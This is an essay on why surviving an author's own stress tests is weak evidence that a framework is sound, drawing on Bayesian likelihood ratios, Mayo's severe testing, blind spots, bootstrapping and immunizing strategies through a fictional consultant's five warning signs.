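# Why surviving its author's own stress tests is weak evidence for a framework

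## What does an author claim by saying that a framework survived their own tests?

People who build theories, methods or security designs usually test them before sharing them, and many report that they attacked their own work and could not break it. A framework here is any connected set of claims, rules or design choices that its author offers for use across many cases, such as a scientific theory, a cipher or a management method. A challenge is one attempt to show that the framework fails, and a break is a challenge that shows a real failure. The framework survives a set of challenges if whoever judged them found no break. A test is self-administered when the author, or someone under the author's direction, chooses, runs and judges the challenges.

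Suppose a consultant has a framework in which five warning signs, including a budget that keeps changing and a sponsor who has lost interest, predict which large projects will fail. The write-up ends with a paragraph saying that the framework survived all 40 challenges the consultant put to it. Some were past projects, and others were objections a sceptical client might raise. A project that showed the signs and succeeded, or failed without them, would break the framework. This example is fictional, but paragraphs like this about testing are common.

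A reader could take this claim to mean that the framework is sound, that it is useful, or that its author knows of no case where it fails. Only the last follows directly.

A framework is sound if it has no failure that matters in any case within its stated use, and flawed if it has at least one. Surviving 40 tests would show that it is sound only if those 40 cases were the only ones, or if the author had picked them so well that any flaw was bound to show up among them. Soundness is also different from usefulness. The five signs might hold in every project and still not help a client, because they appear only in the last month, when everyone involved already knows. A flawed framework can still be worth having, since a warning that is wrong about one project in six may save a company money if the alternative is no warning.

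The remaining claim is only that the consultant tried 40 times and doesn't know of a case in which the framework fails. Even that takes some trust, and it could be true although the consultant may have met a project that looked like a failure and decided that it wasn't one, or may have broken an early version and then changed it. Inferring that the framework is sound because its author knows of no failure is a mistake cryptographers know well. In *Security in the Real World*, a talk to security professionals, Schneier (1999) called it a fallacy for designers to conclude that an algorithm is secure because they cannot break it.

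### Five decisions in any test

To test a framework, somebody has to choose the challenges, carry them out, judge whether each one succeeded, decide when to stop, and report the result. In a driving test, the learner only drives. The examiner picks the route, gives the instructions, marks the faults, ends the drive, and files the result.

The consultant made all five decisions: which projects and objections to use, how to work through them, whether any of them broke the framework, when to stop, and how to report the result. The consultant also sells the framework, and so benefits if it survives. Even an honest author has to draw challenges from the cases that come to mind, decide whether a project that finished a year late "failed", and choose when to stop. Any one of these decisions can be enough to leave a flaw hidden.

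Evidence from airports suggests that the result can change when a different person takes over just one of them. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs covert tests in which role players try to carry prohibited items through airport checkpoints. Local TSA staff used to run these tests, but in fiscal year 2015 headquarters hired a contractor to run the same type of test at 40 airports. The screeners did worse against the contractor. According to *Aviation Security* (2016), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, the TSA then judged its own earlier results unreliable because the pass rates probably overstated the screeners' real performance.

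The suspected reason was that screeners could tell who the testers were. Officials at 7 of the 10 airports GAO contacted said they had trouble finding anonymous role players, and one smaller airport struggled to find local staff whom the screeners would not recognise. Zenko adds in *How Not to Red Team* that testers who feel a professional bond with the people they are testing can give themselves away unintentionally. The scores are classified, so the size of the gap is not public. The gap narrowed during a further six months of contractor testing, which TSA headquarters attributed to better communication with the people responsible for the local tests. So insiders can apparently learn to test more strictly, at least when they can compare their results with an outsider's.

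Reporting is the easiest of the five decisions to overlook, because a report can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer may say only true things but may leave things out. He mentions that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. Unlike a buyer who can look at the box and add up all the signs, a buyer who has only the arguer's word must also allow for whatever he chose to leave out. A reader of the consultant's "40 out of 40" must make the same allowance, because the sentence could be true even if the consultant set aside a dozen other challenges as badly posed.

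### Selection effects, odds and red teams

The blue stamp is a case of a selection effect, which arises when the way somebody gathers or passes on data limits what the data could have shown. Nick Bostrom's *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* explains this with an example from the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington. Somebody catches a hundred fish in a pond, all longer than six inches, using a net that cannot catch small fish. The catch is not good evidence that the pond holds few small fish, because it would have looked the same if the pond held many. The consultant's 40 challenges were limited in a similar way, since they could include only what the consultant happened to know, remember and think worth trying.

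Odds express confidence in a claim by comparing the probability that it is true with the probability that it is false. Prior odds are the odds before new evidence arrives. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, uses the example of a patient from a population with one sick person for every four healthy ones. Before any test, the odds that this patient is sick are 1 to 4.

The likelihood ratio measures how far the new evidence should move those odds. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false. Suppose that a medical test comes back positive for 90% of sick people and also for 30% of healthy people. A positive result is then three times as probable in a sick patient as in a healthy one, and the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the prior odds by it gives

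(1 : 4) × 3 = 3 : 4,

which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. The patient is still more likely to be healthy than sick, although the result was real evidence of sickness. Most of the work in this sum comes from the 30%. If the test came back positive for 89% of healthy people, a positive result would mean almost nothing, however reliably it picked out the sick. In the same way, the value of the consultant's 40 survivals depends heavily on how often a flawed framework would have survived them too.

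A red team is a group whose task is to attack a plan, system or argument as an opponent would. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) limits the term to people authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation's security. The UK Resilience Academy's *Red Teaming Handbook* uses it more broadly, for independent challenges to an organisation's plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions, which would include the consultant's five signs.

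In 2015 ABC News revealed that red teams from the Department of Homeland Security had posed as passengers and got mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, but the screeners still missed the fake explosive taped to his back. As Zenko notes, the department's inspector general told Congress that the testers had no specialised background or training.

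### Checking that something works, and searching for where it fails

A functional test can show whether a word processor prints. The user plugs in a printer, presses the button and looks for a page. Schneier contrasts this with testing an encryption product. If it encrypts a file and decrypts it back to the original, the product works, "but you have no idea if it's secure or not". A thousand people could use it for a month and learn little more about its security, because its value lies in what it stops other people from doing.

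Schneier makes the same point with a telephone in *Why Computers Are Insecure* (1999). The owner of an encrypted phone makes and receives calls, then tries to eavesdrop on it and fails, but still does not know whether it is secure. By trying to eavesdrop, the owner has tested the phone's security themselves, but the attack may have failed because the phone is good or because the owner is a poor eavesdropper, and the owner cannot tell which.

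Ordinary users sometimes find a security flaw by accident, so Schneier's claim that no amount of functional testing can ever uncover one is too strong if taken literally. His reason for it holds up better. Safety engineers mostly guard against random faults, while security engineers face an intelligent opponent who will force the worst possible fault at the worst possible moment, and normal use almost never produces that combination.

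Much of the consultant's testing could be functional. Suppose that 30 of the 40 challenges were well-known failed projects, and that the consultant looked for the five signs in each and found them. Those 30 challenges show that a person can apply the framework and get the expected answer when everybody already knows it. A search for the framework's failures would begin with projects that showed all five signs and came in on time, and projects that collapsed without showing any.

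Schneier's contrast applies only partly here, because no enemy is trying to defeat the five signs (at least until managers learn which signs get a project cancelled and begin to hide them). But the cases in which a framework fails may be rare and look nothing like the ones its author had in mind, so somebody has to look for them. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *Severe Testing*, treats such a search as a minimal requirement of evidence. A test is severe if a conjecture would very probably have failed it if the conjecture were false. If people keep a conjecture after doing little or nothing that would have refuted it, it has not passed a severe test.

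Even a determined search for flaws leaves some uncertainty. Schneier says that full security reviews, which cover everything from the specification to the source code, cannot show that a product is secure.

### Weak evidence is still evidence

An author's report that a framework survived their own tests is weak evidence that the framework is sound. It still counts in the framework's favor, and its weakness is no reason to think the framework is unsound.

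The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) states that evidence supports a hypothesis if, and only if, the evidence is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Authors sometimes find flaws in their own frameworks, and some of those frameworks are never published. Survival is therefore at least a little more probable for a sound framework than for a flawed one, so its likelihood ratio is above 1, even if only just. The ratio would be exactly 1, and survival would be no evidence either way, if the tests could not have revealed any flaw. Survival would count against the framework only if it were more common among flawed frameworks than among sound ones, and it is hard to see why it would be.

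People do mistakenly treat weak support for a claim as evidence against it. Brown University (2011) described experiments in which the psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman asked how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Some participants first read that the Senate had passed a bill offering a $250 tax credit for buying such a car. They gave lower estimates than people who had read nothing about it, although others who saw the sentence about the credit on its own rated it as favourable evidence. Similarly, when participants could either take a certain $10 or gamble on receiving $30 if a predicted event occurred, those who had seen a weak reason to expect the event were less willing to gamble. The researchers suggested that people focus on the one weak reason they are given and neglect other ways the outcome could come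 about. A reader who finds the 40 challenges thin, and ends up trusting the five signs less than before hearing of any test, may be making the same mistake.

Weak evidence for a claim can reasonably lower someone's opinion of it if they expect the person presenting it to have chosen the strongest evidence available. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) reports an experiment in which 723 participants judged whether five hidden sticks were longer or shorter than five inches on average. A contestant who could see all the sticks, and who stood to gain from one particular verdict, chose one stick to reveal. When that stick favoured the contestant's side only slightly, as a six-inch stick does for "longer", the 485 participants who expected contestants to show their strongest stick moved against the contestant's side, to about 35 on a scale where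 50 was neutral. The 238 who did not expect this stayed at about 50. The first group's reaction was reasonable because a contestant who had a nine-inch stick would surely have shown it.

The consultant may be in that contestant's position. Someone who has sold the framework for ten years could have followed up clients' projects, and would advertise a good record prominently. If the brochure offers only 40 self-chosen challenges, a reader can fairly suspect that the record is poor or that the consultant never looked. The missing record then lowers confidence in the framework, though the survivals still count slightly in its favour. A consultant who finished the framework last month could not have such a record yet, so its absence is no reason for suspicion.

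## How much should surviving a test raise confidence?

The sum that gave the odds on the sick patient also works for frameworks. Being sound takes the place of being sick, and survival takes the place of the positive result. Writing P for "the probability of",

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(survival if sound) / P(survival if flawed),

where the odds compare "sound" with "flawed". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a sound framework always survives, so that the top of the fraction is 1. (If judges sometimes declare a sound framework broken by mistake, the top is less than 1 and the ratio is smaller.)

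The bottom of the fraction depends on the test's detection rate, d, which is the probability that the test would reveal a flaw if there were one. A flawed framework survives whenever the test misses, and that has probability 1 − d. So

likelihood ratio = 1 / (1 − d).

| Detection rate | Likelihood ratio | A 10% chance of being sound becomes | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 53% | 91% |
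| 50% | 2 | 18% | 67% |
| 10% | 1.11 | 11% | 53% |

If a framework passes a test that finds half of all flaws, someone who gave it a one in ten chance of being sound beforehand should still give it less than one in five. Most of the gain in confidence comes at high detection rates. Passing multiplies the odds that the framework is sound by 10 if the test detects 90% of flaws, and by 100 if it detects 99%.

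Statisticians call a test's detection rate its power. *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny* (Mayo, 2006) recounts that Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of modern hypothesis testing, thought it "a little rash" to call a hypothesis confirmed because a supposedly reliable test had failed to reject it. He advised looking at the test's power first.

### Forty challenges and a blind spot

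We can apply the rule to the consultant with invented numbers, though an author can estimate a real detection rate, for instance by planting known flaws. Suppose a client starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the five signs are sound, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that, if there is a flaw, each of the 40 challenges has a 10% chance of exposing it, and that the challenges are independent, so a miss on one doesn't change the chances on the others.

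A flawed framework then gets past one challenge with probability 0.9, and past all 40 with probability 0.9^40, or about 0.015. The likelihood ratio is about 68, and

(1 : 9) × 68 = 68 : 9,

which is a probability of about 88%. So weak challenges can add up to a strong test. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, give a conventional scale on which any ratio between 30 and 100 is "very strong evidence".

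This result assumes that the challenges are independent, and they probably aren't, because they all came from one person with one career. Suppose the consultant has only ever worked on software, and the five signs fail on railways. A forty-first software project won't reveal that, nor will a four-hundredth. The flaw is in the consultant's blind spot, the set of flaws that none of the consultant's own challenges could reveal.

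Now suppose there is an 80% chance that a flaw, if there is one, lies in the blind spot. In that case the framework is certain to survive. In the other 20% of cases the challenges have a fair chance at the flaw, and all 40 miss it with probability 0.9^40 as before. Adding the two gives

P(survival if flawed) = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9^40 ≈ 0.803.

The likelihood ratio falls from 68 to about 1.25, and the client's confidence rises only from 10% to about 12%. On the same scale, any ratio between 1 and 3 is "anecdotal".

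More challenges of the same kind would barely help. They shrink the second term, 0.2 × 0.9^40, but leave the 0.8 unchanged, so the ratio can never exceed 1/0.8 = 1.25. The first ten challenges raise the client's confidence from 10% to 11.3%, the next thirty raise it to just under 12.2%, and a million more would add less than a twentieth of a percentage point. If the framework is flawed, the chance that a challenge exposes the flaw falls from one in 50 for the first challenge to about one in 2,700 for the forty-first, because a flaw that 40 challenges have missed is almost certainly in the blind spot.

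If the chance that a flaw lies in the blind spot is b, the ratio cannot exceed 1/b. Even a blind spot of 5% would cap it at 20, well short of 68. Shrinking the blind spot therefore does more to strengthen the evidence from survival than adding challenges does. If the consultant kept to 40 challenges but varied them enough to cut the blind spot from 80% to 40%, the client's confidence would rise to about 21%.

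### The rule of three

Under the statistical "rule of three", if n random trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 40 random trials, that is 7.5%, close to the exact figure of 7.2%.

The rule comes from asking how high the failure rate could be before a clean record became surprising. If a framework fails in a fraction p of cases, then 40 random cases all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^40. That probability is 5% when p is 7.2%, and lower when p is higher.

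Suppose the consultant had picked 40 projects at random from all the large projects of the past twenty years. If the signs had misled in none of them, that would be good grounds for saying that they mislead in fewer than about one project in 14. It still wouldn't show that the framework is sound, since a failure rate of one project in 20 would also fit that result reasonably well.

But the consultant chose the projects, and the rule doesn't apply to chosen cases. Suppose that the five signs fail on every government project, and that these make up 30% of all large projects. The chance of drawing 40 projects at random and getting no government ones is less than one in a million. But a consultant who has only worked for private companies, and picks 40 projects from memory, will leave them out every time. The rule would then put the failure rate below about 7% when it was really 30%. For the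 challenges that were objections from an imagined client, the rule is meaningless, because there is no population of objections to have a failure rate.

### Popper's severe tests and Mayo's severity requirement

The philosopher Karl Popper asked when surviving a test supports a theory, without assigning the theory a probability. He thought scientists learn by making bold conjectures and then trying to refute them. In his view, an observation supports a theory only if it came from a serious attempt to refute that theory, especially one that looked for faults where existing knowledge suggests they might be. He called a theory that had survived such attempts "corroborated", meaning that it had passed its tests so far, which gave little assurance about how it would do in future.

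Popper never managed to say exactly what makes an attempt to refute a theory serious. One of his answers was that the theory should predict something its existing rivals do not. Mayo objects that the first explanation anybody offers would then count as the best tested, because it has no rivals. Popper's other answer was that the result has to come from sincere efforts to overthrow the theory, but he admitted that nobody could turn this into a formal rule.

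Mayo thinks sincerity isn't enough. This matters for authors who test their own work, because many of them are sincere. The consultant could spend a month honestly trying to make the five signs fail and never think of a railway.

Mayo's requirement that a false claim would very probably have failed the test concerns what the test could have found. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, she calls a result "bad evidence, no test" if the method was almost certain to agree with the claim whether or not it was true.

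Her everyday example is a student, Isaac, whose school wants to know whether he is ready for college. A high mark on an exam covering the last two years of high school is good evidence that he is, but the same mark on an exam for twelve-year-olds is not, because many students who aren't ready would also get it.

She also describes a real case of researchers testing their own work. Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins, at Duke University, built a model to predict which chemotherapy would work for which patient, and more than 100 patients signed up for trials based on it. The usual way to check such a model is to hold back some of the data and see how well the model predicts it. According to a student who raised concerns, the developers kept only the samples that fitted the model best and removed over half of the originals. When Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, at another cancer centre, kept the held-back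 data separate from the data used to build the model, its predictions were no better than chance. A useless model would also have passed the developers' check.

A test is severe only with respect to a particular claim and particular data, and Mayo (2022), in *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)*, warns against calling a test severe in itself. If all 40 projects from the hat come out clean, the claim that the signs fail in fewer than 7.2% of projects has passed a severe test, because if it were false there would have been at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. But the claim that they fail in fewer than 1% has not passed a severe test, because a framework that failed in exactly 1% of projects would still produce 40 clean results about two times in three.

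### Does severity still count once the results are in?

Mayo belongs to a tradition she calls error statistics, which judges a method by how often it would lead people to wrong conclusions. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers are Bayesians, who judge evidence by how far it should shift the odds between two hypotheses. They measure this shift with the Bayes factor, another name for the likelihood ratio. The two camps disagree about whether the severity of a test should affect how people interpret its result.

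Many Bayesians think a test's severity should not affect how much surviving it raises confidence. They hold to the likelihood principle, which says that data bear on hypotheses only through how probable each hypothesis made those data. Results that could have occurred but didn't are therefore irrelevant. Van Dongen and colleagues accept that a Bayes factor is the same whether or not the test was severe, but they think severity matters earlier, when researchers choose their hypotheses and design the experiment.

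In their view, one way to make a test severe is to predict something specific. They borrow an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which one theory predicts rain in Turin on exactly three days next month and another also predicts which three. A 30-day month has over a billion possible patterns of wet and dry days. The first theory is right in 4,060 of them and the second in one, so the second is far more impressive if its prediction comes true.

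A test also needs enough data to be informative. In one calculation, researchers compare two groups of 36 people, assuming a real effect of modest size. The evidence has a 55% chance of being inconclusive and a 9.6% chance of wrongly favouring "no effect". With 190 people in each group, those chances fall to 1% and 0.2%.

Mayo replies that good planning doesn't help a reader who has to judge a result that somebody went looking for. Suppose a drug trial finds no benefit, and the researcher searches the patients by age, sex and occupation until some subgroup appears to have done better. The Bayes factor for that subgroup is the same as if the researcher had named it in advance, but such a search will often find an impressive subgroup even when the drug is useless. A Bayesian could give the subgroup claim a low prior probability, but Mayo thinks this misplaces the fault, because even if the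 claim is believable, the search was a poor way to find out if it was wrong.

Van Dongen and colleagues also disagree with Mayo about which alternatives a claim should be tested against. Van Dongen and colleagues say that a single white swan is enough for a stringent test of "90% of swans are white" if the alternative is "all swans are black", although they would want a large sample if the alternative were "fewer than 80% are white". Mayo replies that one white swan refutes "all swans are black" but is almost no evidence that the figure is 90% rather than, say, 30%. The consultant's challenges could mislead in the same way. Finding the five signs in 30 famous failures is strong evidence against the signs turning up at random, but no evidence against their turning up in nearly every large project, including the ones that succeed.

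The Bayesians' main counterexample concerns a leak at a water plant. The water is normally at 150 degrees Fahrenheit, 153 would be an emergency, and the average of 100 readings is 152, with a standard error of 1 degree. On Mayo's account, this is good evidence that the true temperature is above 150 but poor evidence that it is above 153. Van Dongen and colleagues point out that she would say the same about 153 if the normal temperature were 100, even though 152 would then obviously mean that something was badly wrong. Mayo replies that a reading so far above normal would make anyone suspect the thermometer, and that being much closer to 153 than to 100 doesn't mean the water is above 153. Her argument seems stronger, because a manager who saw 152 where 100 was normal should certainly act, but wouldn't need evidence that the water was above 153 to do so.

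### Rivals that nobody has thought of

The severity standard has its own problem with very general theories. Newton's theory of gravity passed test after test for two centuries, but general relativity, which nobody had yet thought of, predicted the same results to within the accuracy of the instruments. If general relativity is true, Newton's theory was almost certain to pass those tests even though it was false. Roberts concludes in *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety* that, by Mayo's standard, none of those tests was even slightly severe.

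Roberts also gives a way to raise the same problem for any theory about the whole universe. All tests of the theory so far must have taken place in some region of space and time. A rival theory could add a field that is negligible in that region and strong elsewhere. If the rival is true, the original theory is false even though it has passed every test so far.

According to Roberts, Mayo answers that scientists can test a theory piece by piece, by checking for particular errors. The 1919 eclipse expeditions, for example, checked whether general relativity was wrong about how far starlight bends as it passes the sun. The philosopher Larry Laudan complained that this changes the subject from the theory to its consequences. Roberts adds that even a single error is hard to isolate. An unnoticed cloud that acted like a lens could have bent the light reaching one set of photographs but not the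 other, and no test could rule out every cause of that sort. He suggests calling a test severe only relative to a stated set of background assumptions.

In her 2025 paper, which answers van Dongen and colleagues rather than Roberts, Mayo accepts part of the conclusion. At any stage, she writes, "only limited aspects of theories are severely warranted", and a good account of evidence should reflect that. She thereby gives up on severe tests of whole theories, but her account describes how physicists treated the eclipse results. They had to rule out several ways of saving Newton's theory one at a time, and a precise measurement of the bending of light came only with radio observations of quasars in the 1960s.

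Bayesians can avoid the problem more easily by giving far-fetched rivals a low prior probability. In the consultant's sum, that means making the blind spot small. Roberts thinks this is justified when the rivals involve undiscovered fields. It would be much harder to justify for the five signs, where the untried cases include things as ordinary as railways.

### What both schools would tell the consultant

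The two schools largely agree about the consultant's 40 challenges because both of their measures depend on the detection rate d, the probability that a flawed framework would have failed. The Bayesian's ratio is 1/(1 − d), and Mayo's measure is d itself. Without a blind spot, d is about 98.5% for the 40 challenges together, and both schools would count survival as strong evidence. The 80% blind spot lowers d to about 20%, which would make survival weak evidence by either measure.

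Their disagreement about searching through data also matters less here. A Bayesian who treats the 40 results as a random draw will be misled. One who treats the whole report as the evidence, including the fact that the consultant picked the challenges, will find that someone whose framework was flawed would very probably produce such a report.

They would still describe the result differently. Mayo does not want degrees of belief, such as the 10% and the 80%, in an assessment of evidence. A client who began 90% sure of the five signs would end up about 92% sure, and a Bayesian would report the 92%. Mayo would say that the framework was poorly tested, just as a school learns little about Isaac from an easy exam, even if he comes from a suburb where 95% of students are ready for college. She also would not average over flaws that the challenges could catch and flaws that they couldn't. The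 challenges had no chance of catching a flaw in the blind spot, so for her the claim that the framework is sound has not passed a severe test.

A narrower claim has passed such a test, namely that the five signs have no flaw of the kind these 40 challenges could expose. For this claim, the Bayesian calculation gives the full likelihood ratio of 68. The client who initially gave the framework a 10% chance of being sound also gave it an 82% chance of having no flaw of that kind, and surviving the challenges raises the 82% to 99.7%.

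## Could the framework have failed at all?

An author's blind spot can hide a flaw that someone with a different career might expose. But some frameworks can survive anyone's challenges, because every possible result counts as survival. If the five signs are such a framework, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and a client who gave them a 10% chance of being sound before the 40 challenges should still give them 10% afterwards.

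Popper met this problem in Vienna in 1919, while helping the psychologist Alfred Adler work with children in the city's working-class districts. Popper (1962), in *Popper's Account of Scientific Theories*, recalls telling Adler about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler easily explained the case with the theory, although he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that this new case presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold.

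Popper suspected that the earlier thousand cases were no better. Adler had interpreted each one using the theory and then counted it as further support. To show how little this meant, Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. In Adler's terms, both men felt inferior and needed to prove their daring, one by committing a crime and the other by attempting the rescue. Feelings of inferiority may well matter in human life, but neither man's behaviour is evidence that they do if the theory would have fitted the opposite behaviour equally well.

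Einstein's theory of gravity could have failed. The 1919 eclipse photographs would have contradicted it if they had shown the stars near the sun in their usual positions, as nearly everyone before Einstein would have expected. Popper called a theory falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, and he made this the mark of a scientific theory. Falsifiability comes in degrees. For example, "this project will finish at least three months late" is more falsifiable than "this project will have difficulties" because it rules out more outcomes.

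### Roxanne's fuel gauge

A definite claim can also face a test it has no chance of failing. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum retells the philosopher Jonathan Vogel's story of Roxanne, a driver who has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works. One day the gauge reads "full", so she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right. She does the same every day until she has a long list of readings she counts as correct, and infers that the gauge is reliable.

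Her gauge works, but she would have compiled the same perfect record with a broken one. Philosophers call her procedure bootstrapping. Checking the tank with a dipstick could have exposed a faulty gauge.

The consultant would be bootstrapping if they also used the five signs to decide which projects had failed. Suppose a project shows all five signs but finishes on time. The consultant reasons that a project with those signs must have failed in some way the accounts don't show, and records another correct prediction.

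In Titelbaum's example, a king has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a ladies' man. The King orders Giacomo to spend the evening describing his conquests. If Giacomo is a ladies' man, his stories must be true, and if he isn't, he must invent convincing ones. The penalty for disobedience is death, and nobles who know the truth would expose him, so the King can be sure that he will hear convincing love stories either way. Giacomo is in fact a ladies' man, and every story is true. Titelbaum thinks it would still be absurd if the King ended the evening justified in believing the rumour, because he had ordered favourable evidence.

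Titelbaum calls this kind of inquiry a no-lose investigation. It meets three conditions:

1. Before the investigation, the investigator is not justified in believing the claim.
2. The investigator knows in advance that the investigation will not justify believing that the claim is false.
3. The investigator knows in advance that, if the claim is true, the investigation will justify believing it.

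The King's evening already meets the first two conditions. It would meet the third if true stories from Giacomo were enough to justify belief, but Titelbaum concludes that they can't be. He relies on the old idea that an investigation that could not undermine a claim cannot support it either.

Vogel had considered this diagnosis and doubted it. He pointed out that the process by which people come to believe they are conscious can never give the answer "no", yet is surely reliable. Titelbaum replies that this case fails his first condition, since anyone able to carry out the check is already justified in believing that they are conscious. The reply seems right, but it limits the principle to people who start out without good grounds for a claim and hope that the test will supply them. A client reading about the 40 challenges is in that position.

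The philosopher David Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, thinks Roxanne went wrong earlier, when she believed on the first day that the tank was full without having any reason to trust the gauge. In his own example, Raymond visits an island of knights, knaves and fools. Knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger whether he is a knight, hears "yes", and believes him. The answer is slight evidence, because a knave would also say "yes" but a fool would say "no" half the time. If the three types are equally common, a "yes" raises the chance that the stranger is a knight from 33% to 40%, but Raymond treats the question as settled.

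The consultant can avoid both mistakes by using something other than the five signs, such as the delivery date and the final bill, to find out how each project ended.

### Conservation of expected evidence

Titelbaum's principle concerns justification, but probability theory leads to a similar conclusion. Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that the confidence people should expect to have after seeing some evidence, averaged over everything they might see, must equal the confidence they have now. For a framework that will either survive a test or break,

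P(sound) = P(sound if it survives) × P(survives) + P(sound if it breaks) × P(breaks).

This holds because a sound framework must either survive or break, and the two terms on the right are the probabilities of those two cases.

If the consultant has no blind spot, then as before, a sound framework always survives and a flawed one survives all 40 challenges with probability 0.015. A client who starts at 10% should therefore expect survival with a probability of about 11%. Survival would raise the client's confidence to 88%, and a break would lower it to zero. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the client's average confidence is 0.113 × 0.88 + 0.887 × 0, which is 10% again.

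With the 80% blind spot, the client should expect the framework to survive with a probability of about 82%, but survival would raise the client's confidence only to about 12%. The more likely survival is, the less it raises confidence. If survival is certain, P(survives) is 1, the second term is zero, and the test leaves the client's confidence unchanged.

The theorem also shows what was wrong with the witch trials described in 1631 by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned women. The judges took a bad life as proof of guilt, but they took a good life as proof too, because they believed witches try to appear virtuous. They also treated both fear and calm in prison as signs of guilt. Yudkowsky points out that if a good life were evidence of witchcraft, a bad life would have to be evidence against it. The judges therefore could not consistently count both as evidence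 of guilt.

### Four ways to make a framework unable to fail

An author can unintentionally make a framework unable to fail. In *Here be Dragons*, Boudry (2011) describes how belief systems become immune to criticism, using a classification he developed with the philosopher Johan Braeckman. He thinks believers often protect their beliefs without much conscious planning.

The simplest way to protect a framework from failing is to use vague terms. An astrologer can write a horoscope with a specific reading and several loose ones. If an event fits the specific reading, people remember a striking success, and if nothing does, one of the loose readings will usually fit. The consultant's "sponsor who has lost interest" could work in the same way. If a sponsor misses two meetings, the consultant can wait for the outcome and then say the sponsor had lost interest if the project collapsed, or was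 just busy if it succeeded.

An author can also narrow the framework's scope after seeing the result. Boudry retells a story from the magician and sceptic James Randi about a water diviner, someone who claims to sense underground water, who left his failures out of his success rate. The diviner explained that when he failed, his powers weren't working and he was just guessing, so those cases didn't count. He could tell divining from guessing only by seeing whether he had found water. A consultant who says that the signs apply only to "properly run" projects, and decides afterwards which ones were properly run, will have a similarly good record.

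Some authors can explain away any failed test. Parapsychologists, who study supposed psychic powers, have suggested that sceptical observers give off a kind of static called "catapsi" that cancels those powers. Some have also proposed that mistakes in an experiment's method stimulate psychic powers and so improve the results. If both ideas were true, psychic powers would show up in careless experiments and vanish in strict ones. Boudry notes that careless experiments would also produce better results than strict ones if psychic powers did not exist.

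The fourth way is to read criticism as confirmation. Freud held that people who argued against psychoanalysis were protecting their own repressed wishes, as his patients did. The consultant could likewise say that managers who object to the five signs have something to hide. Some of them may, but managers would also object if the signs were wrong, so their objections are hardly evidence that the signs are right.

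Boudry calls such a protection an "immunizing strategy" if defenders bring it in from outside, and an "epistemic defense mechanism" if it is built into the belief system. The diviner's excuse seems to be an immunizing strategy, because somebody could believe in divining and still count every attempt. Freud's idea of resistance is an epistemic defense mechanism, because his theory of the mind implies that people will resist the theory.

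The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum insisted on a similar distinction in Freud's case, arguing that psychoanalysis could be testable even if psychoanalysts refused to face contrary evidence. Boudry agrees that the distinction is worth making where possible, but doubts that it can always be made, since nobody has the authority to say where a theory ends and its defenders' excuses begin. For example, parapsychologists who call psychic powers elusive by nature might be making an excuse or stating part of their theory.

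When a client can draw the distinction, it affects what they should do next. If the consultant says that projects with four signs by month six usually finish at least three months late, the client can test that claim on other projects, whatever excuses the consultant made for the first 40. If the claim is only that such projects "face challenges", more testing is pointless until somebody rewrites it. The reported survivals are weak evidence in both cases, but the first framework may still prove to be good.

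### No theory meets a test alone

Scientists also make excuses for their theories, and they are often right to. The physicist Pierre Duhem, and later the philosopher W. V. Quine, argued that nobody can test a theory by itself, a difficulty known as the Duhem-Quine problem. To get a prediction from a theory, scientists have to add other assumptions, for instance about how their instruments work. If the prediction fails, they know only that the theory or at least one of those assumptions is false.

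The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, imagines astronomers who test a theory of gravity on satellites orbiting a distant radio star. A radio observatory reports positions that contradict the theory. But the astronomers need a theory of radio optics to work out those positions, so they could blame that theory instead, and the observation doesn't settle which theory is wrong.

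Lakatos thought that every research programme has a "hard core" of central claims surrounded by a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions. When a prediction fails, scientists usually change something in the belt and keep the core, which has led to important discoveries. Boudry (2013), in *The Hypothesis That Saves the Day*, gives the example of Uranus, which strayed from the orbit calculated from Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, and astronomers then found Neptune. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos thought that the history of science counts against simple versions of Popper's rule, because they make too many scientists look irrational for keeping supposedly refuted theories.

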